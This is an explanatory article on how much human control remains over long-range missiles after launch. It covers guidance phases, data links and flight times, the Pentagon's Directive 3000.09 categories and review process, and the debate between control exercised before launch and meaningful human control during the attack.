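# Human control and autonomy in long-range missiles after launch

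## How a long-range missile flies and where a person can act

A guided missile corrects its own course after launch. Long-range missiles reach targets tens to thousands of kilometers away. Cruise missiles fly like aircraft, using wings and a small jet engine. Guided rockets and ballistic missiles burn a rocket motor at the start and then follow a high arc, though the rockets travel shorter distances. Minutes or hours can pass between launch and impact, and in that time a ship can sail away or a government can agree to a ceasefire.

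Debates over "human control" of missiles concern what a person can still do after launch and how much that matters. "Autonomy" here refers to what the missile does without further human input. Some officials and analysts hold that a person controls a missile by choosing its target before launch, while others hold that control has to continue during the attack. Both sides are discussing the same technology, most of which is older than modern AI.

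### From launch to impact

Engineers divide a missile's flight into three phases: boost, midcourse and terminal. This division appears in *Guidance and Control*, a chapter of an old US Navy textbook that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, and in *Missile Guidance*, an IEEE reference page.

In the boost phase, a rocket motor accelerates the missile to flying speed and carries it to a point where its guidance can take over. On some missiles the steering surfaces stay locked until the booster burns out. Boost takes seconds for a cruise missile and a few minutes for a large ballistic missile.

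Midcourse is usually the longest phase, in both time and distance. The basic steering method in this phase is inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure the missile's acceleration in three directions. A computer adds up the accelerations over time to get speed, adds up the speeds to get distance traveled, and compares the result with the path that planners loaded before launch. The missile neither sends nor receives signals, so an enemy has nothing to jam. However, small measurement errors accumulate, so accuracy falls the longer the missile flies.

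A cruise missile that stays up for an hour therefore needs an outside reference, such as GPS or another satellite navigation system. It can also use the ground. A radar altimeter measures the height of the land below, and the computer matches the readings against stored elevation maps of a few areas along the route. According to the FAS chapter, this terrain matching can find a large military base but not a particular group of hangars on it. For the last few miles, a camera can guide the missile more precisely, because the computer can compare its pictures with stored images of the target area. Large ballistic missiles can take sightings on stars.

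All of these methods guide a missile to a location. Someone has to choose the location, plan the route and prepare the maps before launch.

The terminal phase is the final approach. A missile aimed at a moving target, such as a ship, usually needs a seeker, a sensor in the missile that finds and tracks the target. An active seeker sends out radar pulses and picks up the echoes. A semiactive seeker picks up echoes from a radar located elsewhere, often at the launch site. A passive seeker only receives signals, such as the heat of an engine or the emissions of an enemy radar. Active seekers have a short range because a missile has room for only a small, weak radar, so the midcourse guidance has to bring the missile close to its target. Engineers use the term "acquisition basket" for the area the seeker can search when it switches on. If the target is outside this area, the missile will probably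 miss.

The terminal phase is also short. A cruise missile flying at 240 meters per second, with a seeker that switches on 20 km from the target, has 83 seconds left to fly. A person has far more time to change the outcome in midcourse.

The American defense analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide guided weapons into those that steer toward a location and those that steer toward a target. The first kind strikes a set of coordinates regardless of what is there. The second kind homes on a signature, such as a radar echo or the sound of a propeller. With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already tracking a particular object when the crew fires. With lock-on after launch, the missile flies to a point, switches on its seeker and homes on whatever fits its stored description of a target. The crew then relies on timing and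 aim to ensure that only the intended target is inside the basket, the area the seeker searches.

### Links to a missile in flight

A person can communicate with a missile after launch only if it has a data link, a radio connection to it in flight, and many missiles have none. The FAS chapter calls a flight path "preset" when nobody can change it after launch. FAS's *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering*, a companion course outline, gives as an example the part of the Harpoon anti-ship missile's flight before its seeker turns on. Soldiers call a missile "fire and forget" when it needs no further input from the launcher.

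A one-way link only carries messages to the missile. An operator can use it to send a new target position, but gets no confirmation that the message arrived and learns nothing about what the seeker has found. A two-way link also carries reports or images back. The Block IV version of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, has a two-way satellite link that operators can use to send it to a different target in flight, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*. Some earlier Tomahawks had a link in the other direction, which transmitted their status to a ground station by satellite, according to a FAS page on the missile. People could use that link to follow the flight, but not to stop the missile.

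A line-of-sight radio link runs straight from one antenna to another, so the curve of the Earth limits its range. By a common rule of thumb, the radio horizon in kilometers is about 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in meters. That is 29 km for a cruise missile at 50 meters and about 22 km for a ship's antenna at 30 meters, so the two lose contact when they are some 50 km apart. An aircraft at 10,000 meters could stay in touch with the same missile out to roughly 440 km. Beyond that, the signal needs a relay, usually a satellite. The Navy chapter, written before such relays were common on missiles, states that a cruise missile flies too low and too far to send pictures back to its launch point.

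### Flight time and room to turn

Long-range weapons differ widely in how long a person has to act and in how much the weapon could do with a new instruction. GlobalSpec, an engineering trade site, lists the Tomahawk Block IV at about 880 km/h with a range of 1,600 km, or about 1.8 hours in the air. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target. Scharre and Horowitz estimate that it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. The times below for rockets and ballistic missiles are rough figures for typical trajectories.

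| Weapon | Flight time | Room to change course |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rocket | Two or three minutes for 70 km | Small. Fins correct the fall, but the motor burns out early |
| Ballistic missile | About 5 minutes for 300 km, about 30 for intercontinental range | Little once the motor stops. Some warheads can steer during reentry |
| Cruise missile | An hour or more at long range | Large, as long as fuel lasts |
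| Loitering munition | Often hours | Largest. It can circle, search and wait |

A ballistic missile spends most of its flight coasting. On the larger types, the last stage can adjust the trajectory for a short time after the main motors burn out, while it releases the warheads. After that, sending a warhead a new target would do little good, because it has almost no means of changing course. A cruise missile has an engine and wings all the way to the target, so a communication link can change its flight more than that of any other type. This is why much of the argument about control after launch concerns cruise missiles.

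Flight time also limits how a weapon can search. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes on enemy radars. The HARM has a range of at most 90 km and travels at over 1,200 km/h, so it flies for only about four and a half minutes. A crew has to fire it at a radar they already know about because it has no time to look for another.

### A moving ship, 800 km away

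Suppose a crew fires a cruise missile at a ship 800 km away, and the missile flies at 240 meters per second, about the speed of a Tomahawk. The flight takes about 56 minutes (800,000 ÷ 240 = 3,333 seconds). If the ship is moving at 15 meters per second (29 knots), it travels 50 km in that time.

The crew can aim ahead of the ship, which works if the ship holds its course. If it turns, it could be anywhere within 50 km of its position at launch, a circle of about 7,900 square kilometers. No missile seeker can cover an area that large at once. The uncertain area is π(*vt*)², where *v* is the ship's speed and *t* is the time since anyone last knew its position, so it grows with the square of the delay. If someone sends the missile a new position five minutes before it arrives, the ship can move only 4.5 km in that time, and the area shrinks to 64 square kilometers, less than a hundredth of its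 earlier size.

Someone can update the missile on the way, which requires a link that works late in the flight and a satellite, aircraft or other sensor still watching the target ship. Otherwise, the missile has to search for the ship by itself. This requires no link, but the missile must search a large area of sea that may hold other ships.

The US Navy's anti-ship version of the Tomahawk carried its own radar seeker and had a range of 460 km, according to the missile database of CSIS, a Washington research institute. At Tomahawk speed, flying that far takes about 31 minutes, during which a target ship could travel 28 km. Scharre and Horowitz group this missile with loitering munitions, which search an area for a target. The Navy had removed it from its warships by 1994.

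A faster missile gives its target less time to move. A ballistic missile covers 800 km in about eight minutes, during which the ship moves only about 7 km. A missile aimed at a building needs no updates to hit it, because the building stays put, but the people in and around it may have changed since launch. Scharre and Horowitz point out that with flights of up to several hours, the people in charge may have no detailed, current picture of the target just before impact and have to rely on what they knew about it when they decided to strike.

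### Controllability, automation, autonomy and AI

Mid-flight controllability is one of four separate properties that discussions of missiles often conflate. It is the ability of a person to change, delay or stop the attack after launch, and it depends on people and their connection to the missile. Current US policy uses "controllability" more broadly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* summarizes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 as requiring that people be able to monitor the outcomes of military AI systems and take corrective action. That could include repairing a system after a bad strike, which would not give anyone control over a missile already in flight.

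Automation means that a machine carries out steps by fixed rules. Autonomy is a weapon's ability to perform a function without further human input, and it makes little sense to call a weapon autonomous without naming the function. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) lists four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A typical precision-guided missile moves and detonates by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, while a person does the targeting. An automatic sentry gun, in contrast, may find targets by itself but be fixed in place and need a person to fire it.

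Writers disagree on where automation ends and autonomy begins. Some reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) classifies traditional homing missiles as automatic weapons because they follow a set sequence and behave predictably. Scharre, quoted by Lipton (2023) in *The New York Times*, says such missiles have "limited autonomy" in refining their path. Both descriptions fit a missile that steers itself by simple rules toward a target a person chose.

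AI is a fourth, separate thing. Weapons had autonomy long before they had anything that people would now call AI. A German torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 meters, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Horowitz, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) treats autonomy as a capability that AI enables, which is often right for new weapons. But adding AI to a missile does not necessarily give it any role in choosing its target. Image-recognition software might only check that the object ahead is the one a person selected.

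Whether a link to the missile exists is independent of whether a person or the weapon picks the target. At least one real weapon fits each combination.

| | A person chooses the target | The weapon system selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Link in flight** | Tomahawk Block IV | Patriot, in its automatic mode |
| **No link in flight** | Trident ballistic missile | Harpy |

Trident, which American and British submarines carry, has no link and very little autonomy in targeting. It steers by inertial navigation and the stars to places that people chose before launch. Nobody can recall it after launch, but it also cannot pick a different target. Harpy has no link either, but its operators send it to an area, where it attacks a radar that fits its criteria. People who hear that a missile "cannot be recalled" may picture something like Harpy when the missile is much closer to Trident.

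Patriot is an air-defense system, but the table includes it because no fielded long-range strike missile is as clear an example of a weapon with both a link and a good deal of autonomy. The missile radios its seeker readings to a computer on the ground, which works out steering commands and sends them back. In automatic mode, the system also selects which incoming missiles or aircraft to engage, while a crew watches and can shut it down. Scharre and Horowitz warn that such engagements can be too quick for the crew to prevent a wrong one, though they can stop the next. A person may therefore have no influence on what passes over the link, even though it is in use throughout.

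Among weapons for attacking ground targets, Anduril's Altius, a family of American drones, may belong in the same cell. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Altius can carry out a whole mission on its own under an operator's supervision. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put the drone in the Tomahawk's cell instead. The same hardware can therefore move to a different column when the operating procedure changes. Among missiles, the debated case is LRASM, an American anti-ship missile with a data link and sensors for finding ships on its own.

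The left column of the table, where a person chooses the target, also has a weakness. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that gathers sensor data and assigns targets increasingly matters more than the munition. If an officer approves a target from a list generated by such software, the missile belongs in the left column, but it is unclear how much of the choice was the officer's.

### In, on and out of the loop

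The most common shorthand for human control is "the loop," meaning the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, people have no part in the attack after activating the weapon. American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although Pentagon officials and others often speak as though it did.

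The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not used consistently. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for a NATO air-power center, defines "in the loop" as complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" as control over its planning only. However, "on the loop" usually implies that a person can step in.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using the "loop" terms altogether. He argues that the label depends on which task the loop describes. In a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car in front, the driver is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for holding speed and distance, which the driver only watches. He also objects that the terms set no minimum for the quality of human involvement, so a person who approves everything without looking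 still counts as in the loop.

Missiles lend some support to his first complaint, because Trident's classification depends on the definition used. Scharre and Horowitz count a weapon as having a human in the loop if it engages only targets that a person has decided on, as Trident does. Under Cowen and Williams's definitions, the person appears to be on the loop, with control over the plan but nothing after it. If the loop is the flight itself, the person is out of the loop, since nobody can intervene between launch and impact.

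## The view that control is exercised by choosing the target before launch

Nobody can recall a Trident missile after launch. On one view, people still control it fully because they chose every place it can hit. On this view, a person exercises control by picking the target, knowing how the weapon behaves and accepting the risk that something will go wrong. A link to the missile after launch may be useful, but control does not depend on it.

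US policy on autonomous weapons mostly follows this view. The main document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It sorts weapons by who selects the target and contains much less about what a person can do after launch.

### The artillery comparison

Suppose an artillery crew fires a shell at an enemy position 20 km away. The shell takes roughly a minute to land, and nobody can steer it or call it back. Most people would still say that the crew had some control over the attack, because an officer chose the target. The gunners knew how widely their shells usually scatter, and the officer accepted the risk that one might land wide or that someone might walk into the area before it landed. If the shell kills the wrong people, investigators will ask what the officer knew at the moment of firing and whether the decision was reasonable,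 not why the shell couldn't be redirected in flight.

A cruise missile flying to stored coordinates is similar to a shell but more accurate. Its guidance corrects for wind and drift, so the result is closer to what the officer intended.

Deciding before launch also has practical advantages. Planners may have hours or days to study images of a target, take legal advice and estimate the harm to civilians, while an operator watching the last minutes of a flight has little time and often a poor picture. A missile that can strike only one place is easy to predict, and it is clear afterwards who chose the target. Requiring a radio link to the operator would rule out weapons in places where enemies jam radio signals. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives operations with poor or no communications as the main expected use of autonomous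 weapons.

The comparison has two weak points. A long-range missile can fly for an hour, sixty times as long as the shell, so far more can change before it arrives. A missile with a seeker also homes on whatever fits its stored description, while a shell has no sensor for telling one object from another. The comparison works best for missiles that steer to a location. For missiles that home on a target, people who hold this view need a further argument, which the directive contains.

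### How the directive sorts weapons

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls the 2023 text the first major update since then. He led the working group that drafted the original, and Horowitz was the official in charge of the update. Scharre and Horowitz are also two of the analysts who most often explain the policy, and their role in writing it makes them well informed but not independent.

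Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting a target means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, to attack. One kind of autonomous weapon, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, lets operators step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," but it does not need their approval to attack.

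A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that the military intends to use only against individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, rather than any tank of a given model. As long as the operator decides which targets to attack, the weapon can find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator selected, time the shot, and home in on the target at the end of its flight.

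A data link does not affect whether a missile counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A missile that selects which ships to attack is autonomous even if it sends back live video and an operator can order it to stop. The stop command only places it in the operator-supervised category of autonomous weapons.

The Congressional Research Service notes that weapons are categorized by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is, so adding AI does not by itself change a missile's category.

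The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend to do with it. A missile that can pick its own targets therefore seems to meet both definitions if its owners plan to fire it only at targets they have selected. The directive partly addresses this overlap by considering modes of operation. When officials decide whether to review a weapon, they don't treat it as merely semi-autonomous if its owners intend it to work autonomously in any mode. But a weapon can be able to pick its own targets without having an approved mode for doing so. Just Security points out that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons in the semi-autonomous category.

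The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, shows how this can lead to disputes. Its manufacturer says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A United Nations report described its possible use against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts then concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Inspecting the drone would not settle the dispute, because it depends on how the operators used the drone.

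### Why fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous

A missile that locks on after launch finds its target when no person is watching. The Department of Defense still classifies such missiles, along with other fire-and-forget weapons, as semi-autonomous if their users rely on "tactics, techniques, and procedures," or standard military methods. These must maximize the probability that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its acquisition basket are ones an operator selected.

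Suppose a crew fires at a particular frigate and knows that the nearest other ship is 40 km away. If the seeker searches only a small area around the frigate's expected position, it should find no other ship.

This works much better where there are few other ships. If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of *d* ships per square kilometer, the chance that a basket of area *A* contains none of them is e^(−*dA*). For the same missile and software, with a basket of 100 square kilometers, that chance is about 90 percent in open sea with one other ship per 1,000 square kilometers, and about 37 percent in a shipping lane with one per 100 square kilometers.

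The directive sets no minimum for this probability. A crew firing into the shipping lane could follow the best available procedures and still leave the missile more likely than not to find another ship in its basket. It is unclear from the text whether that shot would still count as semi-autonomous. The definition also does not state how large or loose a specific target group may be.

The condition applies to the people who use the weapon as well as to those who design it. Regional commanders have to use weapons in line with their testing, training and doctrine, and make sure that nobody uses a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without specific approval. For a fire-and-forget missile, control before launch therefore includes choosing the target, knowing what else is nearby, and planning the shot so that the missile will not find anything else.

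### Which weapons need senior review

The 2023 update added a flow chart to help officials work out which weapons need approval from the Pentagon's senior leaders. It starts with any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including a modified version of an old one, that someone proposes to develop or field. Officials then work through four questions:

1. Has an earlier senior review approved essentially the same weapon, or does the military intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
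2. Does it defend bases, vehicles or ships with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, striking only equipment, with an operator supervising?
3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again striking only equipment and with an operator supervising?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

If the answer to any question is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. If all four answers are no, it needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. In cases of "urgent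 military need," the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

Before development, the reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there are plans for realistic tests against an enemy who fights back. Before fielding, the tests must have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

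Applied to the kinds of weapon discussed so far, the flow chart gives these results:

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk sent to chosen coordinates | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Anti-ship missile that locks on after launch, with only the selected ship likely to be in its basket | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
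| New missile that searches an area for any warship of one class | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Old missile with new software that lets it choose its own targets | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The results in the table follow from the text of the directive. The Pentagon does not confirm how it has classified particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who declined to comment on the review process for any of them.

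The first question in the flow chart exempts most long-range strike missiles from senior review. That makes sense if choosing the target is what matters, but it means that review depends heavily on how officials classify a missile. If they are too optimistic about what will be in the acquisition basket, the senior reviewers may never see the weapon. As a check, the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding, and a working group can advise them in doubtful cases. Neither the documentation nor the advice is public. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

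Congress sees more than the public does. Laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver and to send the defense committees a yearly report through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A lock-on-after-launch missile that officials classify as semi-autonomous would presumably not be in that report.

### Limits on time and area

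Some of the directive's rules, including one on what happens after launch, also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, even those that don't require senior review. Under that rule, a weapon must complete its attack within a period and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing.

A missile with a two-way link could do either. A missile without a link can only end the attack. Suppose its crew allows it 30 minutes of flight and a search area of 400 square kilometers. If it reaches either limit without finding the selected ship, it has to give up, for example by diving into the sea. (The 2012 version of the directive also had a rule about weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose contact with their operators.)

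Supporters of this view think this rule answers the complaint that control ends at launch. The commander's decision includes limits, and the missile applies them in flight, much as a time fuze makes a shell burst after a set number of seconds. This is a good answer when the missile is late, lost or unable to find its target. It doesn't help when the missile arrives on time and in the right place but the situation there has changed, because checking the time and its own position can't reveal, for example, that a school bus has stopped beside the target.

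### Why the standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

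Any single rule for human control would be too strict for a ship's crew under missile attack or too lax for a planner choosing a target. A crew facing twenty incoming missiles may have seconds to respond, and a rule that a person must approve each shot could get them killed. A planner choosing a bridge for a cruise missile to strike may have a week to decide.

"Judgment" is also different from "control." According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive calls for people to be involved more broadly in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than to control it manually. A person can make all of these decisions before launch.

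The standard does not include the phrase "human in the loop," but a defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If "in the loop" means that a person approves each target, the official was wrong, because the directive has a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets. If it only means that a person decides to use the weapon, the claim is true, but it would also be true of the Harpy. When the 2023 update came out, Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense, a trade news site.

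American allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care." The British defense ministry also uses the phrase "meaningful human control," but says it achieves this through "context-appropriate human involvement," which is close to the American position.

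The flexibility makes violations much harder to prove. A commander who skips an approval has clearly broken a rule requiring approval of every target, but whether someone used an inappropriate level of judgment is easier to dispute, particularly when the Pentagon decides what was appropriate and does not publish its reasons.

The directive is more explicit about risk. It defines failure broadly, including jamming, decoys, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield." It sets the goal of reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels," and states that this does not mean minimizing the risk by never attacking. The artillery officer also accepts some risk in order to attack when firing a shell that might land wide.

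### Meaningful human command

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt makes a related argument in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Many supporters of the more common standard, "meaningful human control", want people to keep some influence over an attack as it unfolds. Devitt asks whether a commander could instead take responsibility through orders given in advance, since some operations are too fast for people to follow and others are too slow for anyone to stay alert throughout.

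Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, modeled on the advance care directive in medicine. In a care directive, a patient writes down which treatments to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide. People accept the directive as the patient's own decision, even though the patient makes it long before it takes effect. Under Devitt's proposal, commanders would do the slow deliberation beforehand and record what they authorize the weapon to do and under what conditions. They would then be responsible for what it does within those terms.

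For a long-range missile, such a document might name the target and set limits on time and area, much as Directive 3000.09 already expects. It could also list conditions for breaking off the attack, such as a second large ship near the first, and record what the commander knew and what risks they accepted. This would make responsibility easier to trace than under a loose standard of "appropriate" judgment, and would show whether the commander had thought about what might change in flight.

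The medical comparison also points to a problem, because patients cannot foresee every situation and doctors and relatives have to interpret their instructions when the time comes. A missile without a data link has nobody to interpret its instructions after launch, so it can apply only conditions that its designers defined in terms of what its sensors can measure. For example, a missile might be able to follow an instruction not to attack if another ship is within 5 km, but one with a radar seeker could not detect that a crew is trying to surrender.

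### The 2026 order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals with AI in national security. It requires the secretary of defense to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review the directive every year after that. News reports often describe the memorandum as ordering only a review.

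In early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the 2023 text was still the latest known version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new version without publicizing it. By law, it must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

The memorandum gives few clues about what should change. It calls for AI systems that are "steerable" and "controllable." People could largely establish steerability, the ability to shape a system's behavior toward given objectives, before launch. Controllability, in the memorandum's broad sense, fits better with supervision during use. The memorandum also criticizes earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with bureaucracy, so the update could loosen the review process. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about this, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

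Outside analysts have asked for clearer or broader definitions. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to specify how narrow a specific target group must be. CSIS has called for the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise systems and that there be ways to intervene or terminate. The directive already requires clear procedures for operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off, and its AI principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The draft would add fail-safe mechanisms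 that allow manual control. It is unclear how the bill would apply to a missile with no radio link. A preset time limit might count as a way to terminate an attack, or the law might in effect require a link.

### When the facts change during flight

This view faces its hardest cases when a commander's sound decision goes out of date before the missile arrives. Just Security describes a case involving drones, which applies equally to missiles that can search for targets. A brigade launches a swarm against a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. Doing so would arguably break the link to the original human decision, and if the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the mission would be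 responsible.

Choosing a target before launch gives less control over what the missile hits if the target can move. A tank driving cross-country at 20 km/h covers 6.7 km in 20 minutes. If the tanks began to move when the aircraft spotted them, each could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometers. That circle may also contain other tanks, as well as tractors and trucks that a seeker could mistake for tanks.

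People who hold this view can reply, using the directive, that scattered tanks are a reason to plan better and do not show that control requires a link. The swarm counts as semi-autonomous only if good procedures make it likely to find the selected tanks and nothing else. Commanders who expect the formation to scatter cannot rely on that, but they can get a newer position for the tanks, fire from closer range or wait. They can also draw the permitted area tightly around the formation, so that the weapons end the attack if they find it empty. If they want weapons that will search the whole 140 square kilometers, they are asking for an autonomous weapon, and senior officials should review it as one.

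The reply is partly convincing, but it depends on the commander predicting the problem. If the tanks scatter unexpectedly and the permitted area is too large, nobody will be there to notice. Tight limits will also waste some missiles and let some tanks escape, so commanders under pressure will be tempted to draw the area larger.

Limits on time or area cannot guard against every change after launch. A government may agree to a ceasefire, or civilians may take shelter in a building that was empty at launch. The only defense of the view in such cases is that the commander accepted the risk, as the artillery officer did, and that defense weakens as the flight gets longer. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance in any given minute that something happens which would have made the commander call off the attack. Over *t* minutes, the chance is 1 − 0.999^*t*, which is 0.1 percent for a shell in the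 air for one minute and about 5 percent for a cruise missile in the air for 56 minutes. A commander who would accept a 0.1 percent risk without much thought might reasonably hesitate over 5 percent. The per-minute figure is made up, and the true one would be far lower for a remote radar station than for an apartment block.

A link also does not fix a decision that was wrong from the start. According to NOTUS, early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A person with a live picture of the site might have caught the error, but only by recognizing the building as a school in the last moments of flight. Checking the target list before launch would have been more dependable. Supporters of this view can fairly cite such cases as a reason to put effort into the decision to fire.

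The view is harder to defend when the missile has a data link. If a ceasefire begins while a Tomahawk is half an hour from its target, and its operators can still divert it, hardly anyone would say they may ignore the news because they chose the target properly. The commander's responsibility then seems to last as long as the commander can act. Supporters of the view can accept this but argue that the duty exists only because of the link, so a missile without one is no less under human control. Critics reply that if people ought to stop an attack when they can, militaries have a reason to make sure they are able to stop one.

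## The view that control must continue during the attack

The second main view is that human control must last as long as the attack does. Its supporters argue that an attack continues until impact, so the people responsible for it must be able to foresee what the missile will do, limit its effects and, where feasible, stop it.

The best-known supporters of this view are Human Rights Watch, the British arms-control group Article 36, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. They write mostly about autonomous weapons, but much of their reasoning applies to any weapon that takes a long time to reach its target.

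### How a decision goes out of date

The law of war requires attackers to aim only at military targets. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both rules require a judgment about a particular attack at a particular time.

Suppose an officer orders a missile strike on a bridge because an enemy tank column is due to cross it at noon. The column crosses early, and when the missile arrives, the bridge is full of civilians fleeing the fighting. The officer's reasoning at launch was sound, but the strike would now bring little military advantage and kill many civilians. An officer who knew this could not lawfully order it.

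The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature," which makes them much less likely to become civilian objects between the decision and the strike.

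At UN talks in September 2026, Ireland's delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A cruise missile that flies for an hour has this problem even if it uses no AI.

### Meaningful human control

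Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and asked for such control over individual attacks. A general decision to go to war, or to use a certain weapon, would not be enough.

Heather Roff, an American researcher, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that pressing a button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not real control.

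Roff and Moyes then listed what control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and the place where they will use it. People must be able to exercise judgment in time for it to matter, with the potential to intervene, and someone must be accountable. A military can do most of this before launch, even for a missile with no link. The exception is the potential to intervene once the missile is in the air.

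The ICRC reached a similar position over several years. Moyes and Roff spoke at an ICRC expert meeting in March 2016, Moyes on control over individual attacks and Roff on missiles and loitering munitions. The ICRC (2019) later looked at civilian machines such as industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars. Industry standards for these machines require that people can supervise them, intervene and switch them off, or that they fail safely. The standards also require predictable behavior and limits on where and how the machines operate.

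The ICRC (2021) called for new international rules. It wanted states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended a combination of limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which militaries use them. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

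In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any military fielded them, and it later helped found the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Like the ICRC, it now wants a treaty.

### Intervention and limits set in advance

The ICRC's list combines the ability to intervene during the attack with limits that people set beforehand so that less can go wrong if nobody intervenes. These two kinds of control place very different demands on a missile.

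The previous section used a made-up rate, a 0.1 percent chance each minute of an event that would make the commander call off the attack. Over a 56-minute flight, that gave a risk of about 5 percent. Suppose the operator can stop the missile until two minutes before impact. If the operator notices every such event before then, the risk falls to 0.2 percent, which comes from the last two minutes. If the operator notices only half of them, the risk is almost 3 percent. If nobody is watching the target, a communication link to the missile would leave the risk at about 5 percent.

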